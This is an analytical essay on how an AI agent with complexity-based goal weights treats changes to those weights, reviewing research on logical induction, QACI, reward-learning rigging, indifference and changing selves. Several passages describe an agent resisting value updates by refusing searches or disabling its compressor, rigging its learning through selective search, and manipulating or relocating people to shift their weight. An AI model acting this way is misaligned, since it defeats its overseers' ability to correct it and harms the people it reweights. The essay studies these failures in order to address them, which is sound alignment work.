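But an agent is rarely certain of this. In the earlier example, finding a pseudorandom generator's seed raised the weight of a million-bit string by a factor of about 10 to the power of 300,000. Suppose an agent sees a similar string and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that such a seed exists. The string's expected weight is then about 10 to the power of 299,991 times its plug-in weight. Someone who wanted to change the agent's priorities would have to reveal the seed if the agent used plug-in weights, but a hint that a seed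 might exist could be enough if it used expected weights.

The agent also has little evidence for the probabilities that matter most. Whether a saving occurs once in a billion cases or once in ten billion changes the expected weight by a factor of ten, but the agent would have to examine billions of similar strings to learn which is true from experience.

Expected shares avoid this, because a share is always between 0 and 1. A possibility with a probability of one in a billion can change an expected share by at most one part in a billion. However, the comparison between two items depends on what else is on the list. In the example, A's expected share was 63.1% and B's was 36.9%. Suppose the agent adds a project C whose shortest description is known to be 33 bits long, which gives it a weight of 1,024 units. A's expected share falls to 0.7% and B's to 6.0%, so B now gets about eight times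 as much time as A, even though nothing about either project has changed.

Neither method is clearly better. Raw weights follow directly from a goal that multiplies each benefit by its true weight, but they make the agent act on remote possibilities. Shares make the agent less sensitive to those possibilities, but adding an unrelated project can reverse its priorities.

### Weights that no proof can settle

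With a fixed computing budget, an exhaustive search can in principle find the true weight, and the record of that search amounts to a proof of its value. A logical inductor's expectation of the weight therefore eventually converges to that value.

Without a budget, the agent would have to prove a lower bound on complexity, which a formal theory can do only up to the limit that Gregory Chaitin established in *Computational Complexity and Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem*. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, give an exact version. Let T be any consistent theory that includes some basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Then there is a number c such that T never proves the statement

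$$K(w) > e$$

for any string w and any e of at least c. For each such e, they also prove that T can neither prove nor disprove the statement for all but finitely many strings.

*Surprises in Logic* reports Chaitin's figure for one version of the programming language Lisp, where the limit is at most 2,359 bits more than the length of a program that encodes the axioms. A skilled programmer guessed a few kilobytes for another reasonable language. Descriptions of 35 to 43 bits are far shorter than this, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about projects A and B, although some could still be impossible for other reasons. The theorem does rule out such proofs for most strings much longer than the limit.

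Above the limit, a logical inductor's expectation converges to a number strictly greater than the true weight. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this final expectation is an average over all the worlds consistent with the theory. In none of these worlds is an item more complex than it really is, because the theory can prove, by running the item's shortest program, that the program prints it. But in some of them the item is simpler, and so has a greater weight, because a shorter program that really runs forever stops and prints the item after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number. The theory can't rule this out, and a logical inductor always leaves some probability on what the theory can't disprove, so these worlds raise the average.

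The excess could be large. If the inductor ends up assigning a one-in-a-billion probability to the existence of a description 100 bits shorter, the final expectation is at least 10²¹ times the true weight, and further thought will not correct it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of programs that never halt, a logical inductor comes to assign almost no probability to their halting within any computable number of steps. An agent might therefore be nearly certain that it will never find a shorter description of an archive within any time it can specify, yet still give the archive most of its weight because a shorter description might exist. This seems a good reason to put a time budget in the goal.

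Stronger axioms offer only limited help. Salehi and Seraji prove that no algorithm can produce, for every suitable theory, a string whose complexity is above that theory's limit, so an agent can't keep extending its theory in this way by a fixed procedure. *Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) argues that theories able to get past the limit for many strings would contain a lot of information about which programs halt. It then uses a postulate about the physical world to conclude that nobody could obtain such a theory. An agent could toss a coin a million times and adopt the axiom that the resulting string is complex. The axiom would almost certainly be true, but it would give the agent no information about the items in its goal.

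### Expectations without a function behind them

Perhaps the goal doesn't need a true weight if an agent can never find it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the world, its preferences assign a number to each description, and a program can calculate that number to any desired accuracy. A goal that uses true Kolmogorov complexity fails the last requirement.

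Demski gives a simpler example that also fails this requirement. Pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can output 10 when it finds a press. If there is no press, it keeps reading forever, because no finite part of the history rules out a later press.

The agent can still have sensible expectations. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button, 1/4 that it does so on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. The agent never has to evaluate an infinite history. (An agent with only this goal would press the button at once.)

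Demski's alternative assigns values directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow", rather than to complete worlds. If an event can happen in two ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is. This approach comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent's expectations need not come from a utility function and the agent may revise them however it likes, provided that traders can't easily exploit them.

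The same approach could apply to weights. The agent would have an expectation for B's weight and revise it as it searched, without assuming that a true weight existed. A final expectation above 2^(-K) would then not be an error.

This gives up a standard for judging the agent. Demski acknowledges that if delay has some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will eventually press it. This belief is consistent in the same way as the belief that a program that never halts will eventually halt. The agent's builders might still object strongly, and Demski counts this as an alignment problem.

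A reviewer of the essay agrees that an agent shouldn't have to state its goal in terms of fundamental physics, but doubts that Demski's approach solves the problem. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values of those events. The reviewer also doubts that expectations are usually easier to compute than the utility function behind them. Suppose that coin flips choose a program at the start, and the button goes down when the program halts. A computer can easily simulate this process day by day, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can calculate. That probability is also the sum of the universal distribution over all strings, so an agent would need it to rescale those weights to sum to one.

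Demski later commented that the essay had combined three separate points. He also said that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if expectations about events come first. This is plausible for human values, which nobody can write down as a function. It is less persuasive for a goal that explicitly uses description length, because its designers have already written down the function they want the agent to estimate.

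### A fixed goal with simplicity weights inside it

One proposed goal of this kind is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defines a mathematical function that scores each action an AI could take. The AI can't calculate this function exactly, so its task is to choose an action with a high expected score.

The score depends on what people would have written in answer to a question. Someone stores a question in a computer file, and an answer later appears in another file. The formula uses the answer that would have appeared if the first file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score actions. It treats that answer as a mathematical function and applies it to the AI's possible actions.

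To do this, the formula must find the files among all possible computable universes. It considers pairs of programs, one that extracts a file from a state of the universe and another that replaces it with a different one. Simpler and faster programs get more weight, much as observers with shorter locators do in UDASSA. The formula combines the scoring functions from all the candidate locations, possibly by averaging them.

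If the AI finds a simpler way to locate a file, its estimate of the scores may change, but the formula stays the same. The AI is like an agent that treats B's weight as a fixed number it doesn't know. Leake and Persson assume the AI can make good guesses about such a formula, and the value of the scheme depends on those guesses.

The formula also accounts for information that descriptions share. Several locating programs may need the same instructions for reading the memory of a particular laptop from the physics of its universe. The formula counts those instructions once, and each program then adds only the date and the part of the memory to read. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, measures the simplicity of four such functions together, which favours functions that are similar as well as simple. Without a rule like this, the AI might give too little weight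 to a location just because several programs repeated the same instructions.

The greater danger is that a simple program finds the wrong file. Leake and Persson worry that attackers could create their own copies of the question and so control the answer. Their formula therefore favours matching states of the universe that are closest in time. It also requires each answer to carry a signature, a long string that the people running the scheme can compute but that would take too much computation for the AI or the locating programs to produce. The signature is meant to stop a program from inventing an answer instead of finding one.

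These precautions work only if the wrong locations get little weight in total. If each extra bit in a locator halves the location's weight, an attacker's file whose locator is 30 bits shorter than the right one gets about a billion times the weight of the real file. An AI that thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of such a locator would therefore expect the attacker's file to count about a thousand times as much as the real one.

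## How an agent treats its own future weights

An agent that can predict its own behaviour may foresee that its weights will change. It can then try to prevent the change, bring it about or steer it, depending on what it thinks the weights are.

### One free search

Suppose the agent must choose between project A and project B, and its shortest descriptions are again 40 bits for A and 43 for B. Before choosing, it can run a free search that will find a 35-bit description of B if one exists, which it thinks is 30% likely.

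If the agent's present plug-in weights define its goal, A counts for 8/9 and B for 1/9. If it chooses at once, it picks A, which is worth 0.889. If it searches first, it has a 0.3 chance of finding the shorter description, and its later self will then work on B, which is worth only 0.111 by the present weights. Searching first is worth 0.7 × 0.889 + 0.3 × 0.111 = 0.656. The agent therefore turns down the free search, and would give up as much as 0.233 in value to stop somebody else from running it and reporting the result.

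Now suppose the weights estimate a fixed quantity, so the agent uses expected weights. In units of 2⁻⁴³, A is worth 8 and B is worth 77.5, so without the search the agent chooses B. With the search, it works on B if the 35-bit description exists and on A if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.3 × 256 + 0.7 × 8 = 82.4. This agent would therefore give up as much as 4.9 units to run the search.

The agent that refuses the search is the kind Everitt and colleagues consider safe, because it foresees the change and judges it by its current goal. They contrast it with two faulty designs. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee the change, so it expects 0.889 either way and may run the search without realising that it could abandon A. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the goal it will have then. After a successful search B's share would be 0.970, so this agent expects 0.3 × 0.970 + 0.7 ×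 0.889 = 0.913 and favours the search only because it may end up with a goal that is easier to satisfy. With plug-in weights, then, judging changes by the current goal protects that goal from editing but also gives the agent a reason not to learn.

The safety result also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the result fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, have an inaccurate model of the world, discount the future wrongly or start with slightly wrong values. Such an agent's performance may deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, and its goal may gradually drift.

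### Removing the part that learns

An agent may have to search because its builders wrote the search into its program. It may then want to change that program.

Hibbard (2011) argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will choose not to modify its utility function. Hibbard (2015) spells out these assumptions in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*: the agent has enough computing power to evaluate its options exactly, the world affects it only through its observations, and it changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement.

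But Hibbard also describes a case where the agent's program changes the utility function. If an agent calculates utility from a learned model, the result only approximates what the designers meant, so the program should recalculate it as the model improves. The agent didn't choose these updates, and it may conclude from its present utility function that it should delete them. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

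An agent with plug-in weights can be in the same position. If its compressor is about to run the search above, the agent expects to lose 0.233 by its present weights, so it has a reason to disable the compressor. If it did, its weights would never become more accurate.

One remedy is to build the agent in two stages. The first learns a model without acting, and the second acts on a utility function calculated from that model. The designers decide how much data and computing power the first stage gets. An agent with plug-in weights might, for example, spend a year looking for short descriptions before choosing any projects. Its weights would start out better, but it could still resist later discoveries.

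Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes a different remedy. An agent can't simulate what it would calculate with more computing power, because the simulation would need that extra power. So it looks back instead. For each past action, it calculates how much utility followed:

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here h_j is the history up to step j, and γ is the discount on later utility. The denominator makes recent actions comparable with older ones, which have had more time to produce utility. The agent then looks for a simple program that predicts these values from its record, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It can learn that more computing power usually helps, much as people can predict a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches.

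In the 2015 version, the agent scores each past action with the utility function it had just before that action, so its model of itself learns how the utility function develops. Hibbard argues that this removes the inconsistency, because the program no longer contains steps that conflict with the actions the agent would choose.

This doesn't seem to be enough for plug-in weights. A successful search led the agent to work on a project that hardly counted under the weights it had just before the search. An agent with a long record of such searches would learn to expect about 0.656 from running another and 0.889 from skipping it, so it would still have a reason to disable its compressor. The agent's model of itself also depends on compression, since Hibbard gives simpler programs more weight by the halving rule. Hibbard acknowledges he has no proof that the designers' intention survives as the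 agent develops, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and trying to reduce it.

### Steering the weights

The agent can also protect A and keep learning by searching for shorter descriptions of A but never of B. If it gets A down to 31 bits, A will still count 16 times as much as B even if someone later finds the 35-bit description of B. Every description the agent finds is correct, so someone could detect the bias only by noticing which searches it never ran.

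*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes similar behaviour in agents that learn their values by asking people. Such an agent could question people when they are tired, word its questions ambiguously, or ask about whichever version of the trolley problem, the lever or the push, gave the answer it wanted.

Expected weights remove this reason for searching selectively, because the agent expects the same average weight whichever search it runs. But the agent can still change the weights by changing the items themselves. Under UDASSA, a person's weight depends on how easily a program can find them, so rearranging the world can change that weight.

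People near an easily described landmark would count for more, so an agent could raise someone's weight by building a landmark near them. If a monument beside Ann's house shortened her locator from 300 bits to 280, her weight would rise by a factor of about a million. An agent that multiplied each person's happiness by their weight would gain far more from building the monument than from anything it could do to make Ann happier. It could also raise the weight of the minds it favours by running them on thicker computers.

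The same agent could make someone's pain count for a millionth as much by moving them to a place that takes 20 more bits to specify. This would work less well if the shortest locator found the person before the move and then tracked them. But treating the weights as facts to discover doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can change the weights by moving the person.

### Making the agent indifferent

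Armstrong considers an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its current mixed values. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. By the same mixed values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. This is the same mistake as refusing the free search. If it instead judged each outcome by the values the answer shows to be correct, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

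That correction isn't always enough. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay mixed until it hears the answer. Armstrong therefore requires that no action a can change the average probability that a utility function u is correct:

$$E\big(P(C(u)\mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$$

where C(u) means that u is correct. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Expected weights have a similar property.

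The agent can still have a reason to avoid an answer. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. If it expects to hear that the harder goal is the right one, its expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, even though each goal still has an average probability of one half. So the condition must also hold given any other fact, such as which goal is easier. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets this requirement.

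His alternative is to compensate the agent for each change. When its goal changes from u to v, the new utility function is

$$U = v - E(v\mid u\to v) + E(u\mid u\to u) + C$$

Here u→v means the change goes through, and u→u means a random event with a tiny probability blocks it. C contains the constants from earlier changes. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under the new goal and adds what it would have expected under the old one.

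If the free search succeeds, the agent expects 0.970 from working on B under the new weights. Under the old weights, it expected 0.889 from A. It subtracts 0.970 and adds 0.889, so a successful search is also worth 0.889 in total, and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the search. Afterwards it works on B, because adding the same constant to every option doesn't affect the choice.

Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The result requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility. Because the agent ignores v until the change, it never prepares for its later goal. Minutes before the search, it would sell equipment needed only for B if the sale helped with A even slightly. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference.

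An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the machinery that updates its values. It wouldn't disable its compressor to protect A, but it might delete the compressor to free up memory. It would give up nothing for the search, even though the search is worth 4.9 units if the weights estimate a fixed quantity.

### Learning that the agent can't rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the right career is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

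If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable. It is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R(h) \quad\text{does not depend on } \pi$$

where R̄(h) is the agent's average reward function after the complete history h. The condition must also hold from every point partway through.

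The free search gives a similar test for rules that divide the agent's time:

| How the agent sets A's share | Without the search | Average after the search |
|---|---|---|
| From plug-in weights | 88.9% | 63.1% |
| From the ratio of expected weights | 9.4% | 63.1% |
| By averaging A's possible true shares | 63.1% | 63.1% |

An agent can rig the first two rules. If it favoured A, it would avoid the search under the first rule and run it under the second. It cannot rig the third rule, or expected weights if it uses them directly instead of turning them into shares.

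Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father, even though asking the father would have scored 1 more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that learning is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to choose a guaranteed loss of this kind.

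They also trained agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one case the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking them and took the money, which its mixed reward function scored at 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, but going straight to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it wants its opponent to win. Whether or not it does, it is equally likely to end up favouring white or black, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

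A stronger condition is that the learning be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent merely discovers it. This would be true of the child if the parents always agreed. It is also true in effect of weights based on the Kolmogorov complexity of fixed strings, which no action can change. Ann's weight doesn't qualify, because the agent can change it by building a monument.

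The condition is less protective than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the uninfluenceable process may use strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If you tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by interfering if you instead tell it to maximise the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. An agent could likewise use the locators people would have had if it had never acted, so Ann's monument would add nothing to her weight. But anyone who existed only because of the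 agent's actions would then have no locator and no weight.

To guard against selective search, the agent could use the description lengths that a fixed search procedure would find in a set number of steps, whatever the agent itself looked for. The designers would have to choose the procedure and the number of steps in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in general, that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can still correct it while it runs.

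### Trusting a later self

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other self. A set of properties "tiles" if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones.

Earlier research considered agents that demand proof before accepting a change. By Löb's theorem, such an agent generally can't prove that everything its own rules prove is true, so it struggles to approve a successor that uses the same rules. Separately, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure can certify improvements for every agent and every proposed change. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proof, which avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

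Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An agent following this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, because a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average before the toss.

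The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification. The assumption about utility fails if the agent is rewarded or punished for how it thinks.

Plug-in weights can violate this assumption. One agent might find the 35-bit description and then work on B, while another works on B without finding it. They behave identically, but if each uses its latest weights, the first scores 0.970 and the second 0.111. If the weights instead estimate a fixed quantity, both agents do equally well.

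Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic for an agent to plan everything in one calculation. A better result would let the agent trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. But an agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice and doesn't remember the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and might prefer to modify itself.

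Their main theorem covers agents of this kind, under assumptions that rule out such failures. The agent must know that its later self uses the same decision rule. Each modification may change only one response and can't trigger others. Forcing a response must also be worth exactly as much as choosing it freely.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its later best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what it was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent looking for short descriptions would have to know how much it will gain from a discovery it hasn't made. A later document, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent fall short of this assumption, as long as the shortfall averaged over time shrinks to zero. The agent could still make rare large errors.

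There is only a sketch of how to extend these results to agents that learn by thinking. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. If the agent used them to estimate description lengths, guesses it made before any serious search could determine its choices forever. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated those guesses whenever that is an advantage, but they don't yet know how to make it do so.

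They describe unpublished work by Eisenstat that treats a logical inductor's next set of prices as an observation. Today's price for a sentence φ must then equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_Q P_{n-1}(Q_n = Q)\,Q[\varphi]$$

where Q is a possible list of tomorrow's prices and Q[φ] is the price it gives φ. This would rule out predictable drift every day, not just in the long run. But an agent can satisfy the equation by being certain that its prices will never change. It could then be sure that B's expected weight would stay at 77.5 units, even as it ran a search that was bound to change it to 256 or 1. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a theorem, but they don't have one.

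Demski has since made these decision theory questions a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, he now studies when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. The theorems about expected weights don't settle when to trust another inductor, because they concern what a reasoner expects of its own later estimates.

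## When the change is harmless

Some reweightings are harmless. If the agent shortens its description of project B by one bit and carries on with project A, nobody loses anything, though somebody may if it drops A for B. Four criteria could help to tell harmless changes from harmful ones, although each fails in some cases. A change may be harmless if the weight was an estimate of something that counted all along, if the change makes little difference to what the agent achieves, if the agent approves of it beforehand or afterwards, or if it came about without the agent steering it.

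### A fixed target

Someone who stops insuring a ring after learning that the stone is glass has corrected their estimate of the ring's worth without changing what they value. A change in an agent's weights may be the same kind of correction.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines the view that a person's utilities are their best estimate of one objectively correct utility function, so that every change of value is a change in that estimate. Effie, who is 20, is thinking of joining the army. She considers two objective scales equally likely. Being a soldier is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, and being a civilian is worth 5 on both, so she is indifferent. By 30, she expects to be 90% sure of one scale or the other, so being a soldier will be worth either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She considers these two outcomes equally likely, so the expected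 value of being a soldier is still 5.

Pettigrew proves that this holds generally under two conditions. Effie's present beliefs must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to have, and she must treat questions about objective value as independent of questions about the state of the world. Then she doesn't have to choose between her present and future values, because her present valuation of any act is the average of the valuations she expects to have later. Expected weights have much the same property.

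The condition on beliefs can fail. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but that is no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker condition that applies only when someone knows that their later beliefs will be rational and will develop rationally from their present ones. An agent revises an estimate rationally when it runs a 35-bit program and sees it print B, but not when it forgets to count the length of a library of routines.

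The criterion also fails if the designer never wanted the true complexity to count. Suppose an archivist tells the machine to favour the simpler of the two archives because, in her experience, simple archives are well organised. The machine then discovers that a long stretch of archive A is one page that a faulty scanner saved thousands of times. It shortens its description of A by 4 million bits and puts more effort into A. Its new estimate of A's complexity is more accurate, but is a worse guide to how well organised A is, which is what the archivist cared about.

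Before relying on this criterion, one should therefore ask whether the designer would use the true complexity if it were known. The designer would not use it for the archives, and few designers would use it to weight people by their shortest locators once they saw which people received the most weight.

### Small consequences

A change may also be harmless because it hardly affects what the agent achieves. Suppose each act a gives a payoff u_a(i), between 0 and 1, on each item i, and the agent chooses the act with the highest average payoff, weighted by the items' shares. The shares then change from p to q, and the best act changes from a to b. Judged by the old shares, the switch costs

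$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i\,\big(u_a(i)-u_b(i)\big)$$

The same sum with q in place of p is zero or negative, because b is at least as good as a under the new shares. Subtracting it therefore can't make the total smaller:

$$\text{loss} \le \sum_i (p_i-q_i)\big(u_a(i)-u_b(i)\big) \le \sum_i |p_i-q_i| = 2\,TV(p,q)$$

The second step works because two payoffs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The University of Washington's *Lecture 15*, on random processes, gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to use, the sum of p − q over the items for which p is larger. With only two projects, this is the size of the change in A's share.

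Suppose the agent must choose one project, which pays 1 on that project and 0 on the other. A's description stays at 40 bits.

| B's description | A's share | Total variation distance from the start | Most the agent can lose | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 bits | 88.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 bits | 80% | 0.089 | 0.178 | 0, because it stays with A |
| 40 bits | 50% | 0.389 | 0.778 | 0 if it stays with A, 0.778 if it picks B |
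| 35 bits | 3.0% | 0.859 | 1.717 | 0.778, because it picks B |

At 40 bits the projects tie, and an agent that picks B loses the full amount of the bound, so no smaller bound would hold in every case. At 35 bits the bound is useless, because the loss can't exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The bound also limits the damage from a single discovery. If the agent saves s bits on one item and none on the others, the distance is at most

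$$\frac{2^{s/2}-1}{2^{s/2}+1}$$

whatever the shares were. For one bit this is about 0.172, so the agent loses at most 0.343. For eight bits it is 0.882, which guarantees nothing.

Small changes can still add up. Suppose the agent shortens B's description from 43 bits to 35, one bit a day, and compares its shares each day with those of the day before. A's share never falls by more than 17 percentage points in a day. When the projects tie at 40 bits, the agent stays with A. The next day it switches to B and loses nothing by the previous day's shares, because both projects counted equally then. The agent never records a loss, but by its original shares it has lost 0.778. It therefore has to compare its shares with a fixed starting point.

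The possible loss also depends on how large payoffs can be. If payoffs can reach a million, so can the loss, and without a limit on payoffs, the loss is unlimited too.

A change that causes little loss overall may still cause a large loss for one person. Ben's locator was ten bits longer than Ann's, so he had about 0.1% of their joint weight. If the agent shortens Ann's locator by 20 bits, the total variation distance is only about 0.001, but Ben's weight relative to Ann's falls from about a thousandth to about a billionth. The bound barely reflects this because it weights losses by the old shares, and Ben's was already tiny.

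### Approval before and after

Perhaps the agent itself should judge the change. It might approve beforehand, afterwards or both.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always judge such a change beforehand. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she imagines that Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. A friend who accepted is sure you would be happy too, but you can't know what it is like until you have done it, and doing it will change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes a core preference. Having a child can be such an experience. People can't decide by comparing what the two lives would be like, because they can't yet know what one of them is like.

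The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a reply to Paul by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience they can't describe. It seems reasonable to look, even without knowing what you will experience. Paul answers that someone who decides this way is relying on other people's valuations instead of their own, and isn't choosing based on what the experience is like.

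An agent about to search for a shorter description of B faces a milder problem, because it can work out what its weights would be if the description turned out to be 35 bits long, even though it doesn't know the description yet. An agent about to adopt a new ontology is closer to Paul's cases, because it doesn't yet have the concepts it will later use to state its goal.

An agent's approval after its values change is too easy to get to show that the change was harmless. Once B has 97.0% of the weight, an agent with plug-in weights approves of having switched to B, and it would have approved of any other switch its latest descriptions favoured. Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss a similar problem in law in *As Judged by Themselves*. A legal intervention can be judged by whether it makes people better off by their own judgment, but people who go through a transformative experience might be happy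 with either choice. Pettigrew (2023) notes in *Nudging for changing selves* that people may approve of a government's nudge only because it changed their values.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait. She should still wait. She would be just as glad if she waited and had a different child, so her later approval doesn't favour either choice, and her present preference favours waiting.

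Requiring approval beforehand errs in the opposite direction. An agent that judges by its present plug-in weights refuses to search even when searching would use no resources. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and then pursues them. If the user first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have eventually questioned them on his own.

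Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing an AI system to act only in ways that score at least as high as inaction under each of the person's possible reward functions. Suppose that, for our agent, inaction means carrying on with A. By the old shares, a switch to B would have to score at least 0.889, but it scores 0.111, so the agent would stay with A forever, however short B's description became. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that passes. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

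### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. A person resembles a corporation whose members are their past, present and future selves, and the present self is its chief executive. The chief executive uses its own beliefs but averages everyone's utilities:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here P(s | a) is the probability the present self gives to state s if it chooses a. U_{s,i}(a) is self i's utility in that state for what actually happens there, and the weights α add up to 1. The formula doesn't include what a later self thinks of the option not taken.

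In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation is worth 6 to her at every stage of life. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but it would change her values so that it was worth 18 to her later self. She should join the police only if she gives that later self a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or one quarter.

The same method can settle the choice between A and B. Suppose the agent knows it will find the 35-bit description whatever it does now. A is ahead by 0.778 under the agent's present shares, and B is ahead by 0.939 under its later shares. B comes out ahead overall if the later agent's weight is above about 45%.

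Pettigrew suggests that a person give more weight to selves who share their memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from. Fernando, for example, can commit 10% of his future pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should commit. If the older Fernando objected more strongly, his values would be further from the present Fernando's, so he would get less weight.

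Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that rationality alone requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to one, so the theory gives little practical guidance. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend money on quirky portraits but will prefer charity when she retires. Giving more weight to selves whose values are close to her current ones favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Burri adds that the theory could easily count moral quality as a reason to give a self more weight. But this flexibility also means that almost any change in an agent's weights could be judged acceptable, given suitable α.

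According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats future selves as other people and assumes we can compare utilities between selves. Shares give the two projects a common scale, but someone still has to decide that a share of 0.9 means as much to the later agent as to the earlier one.

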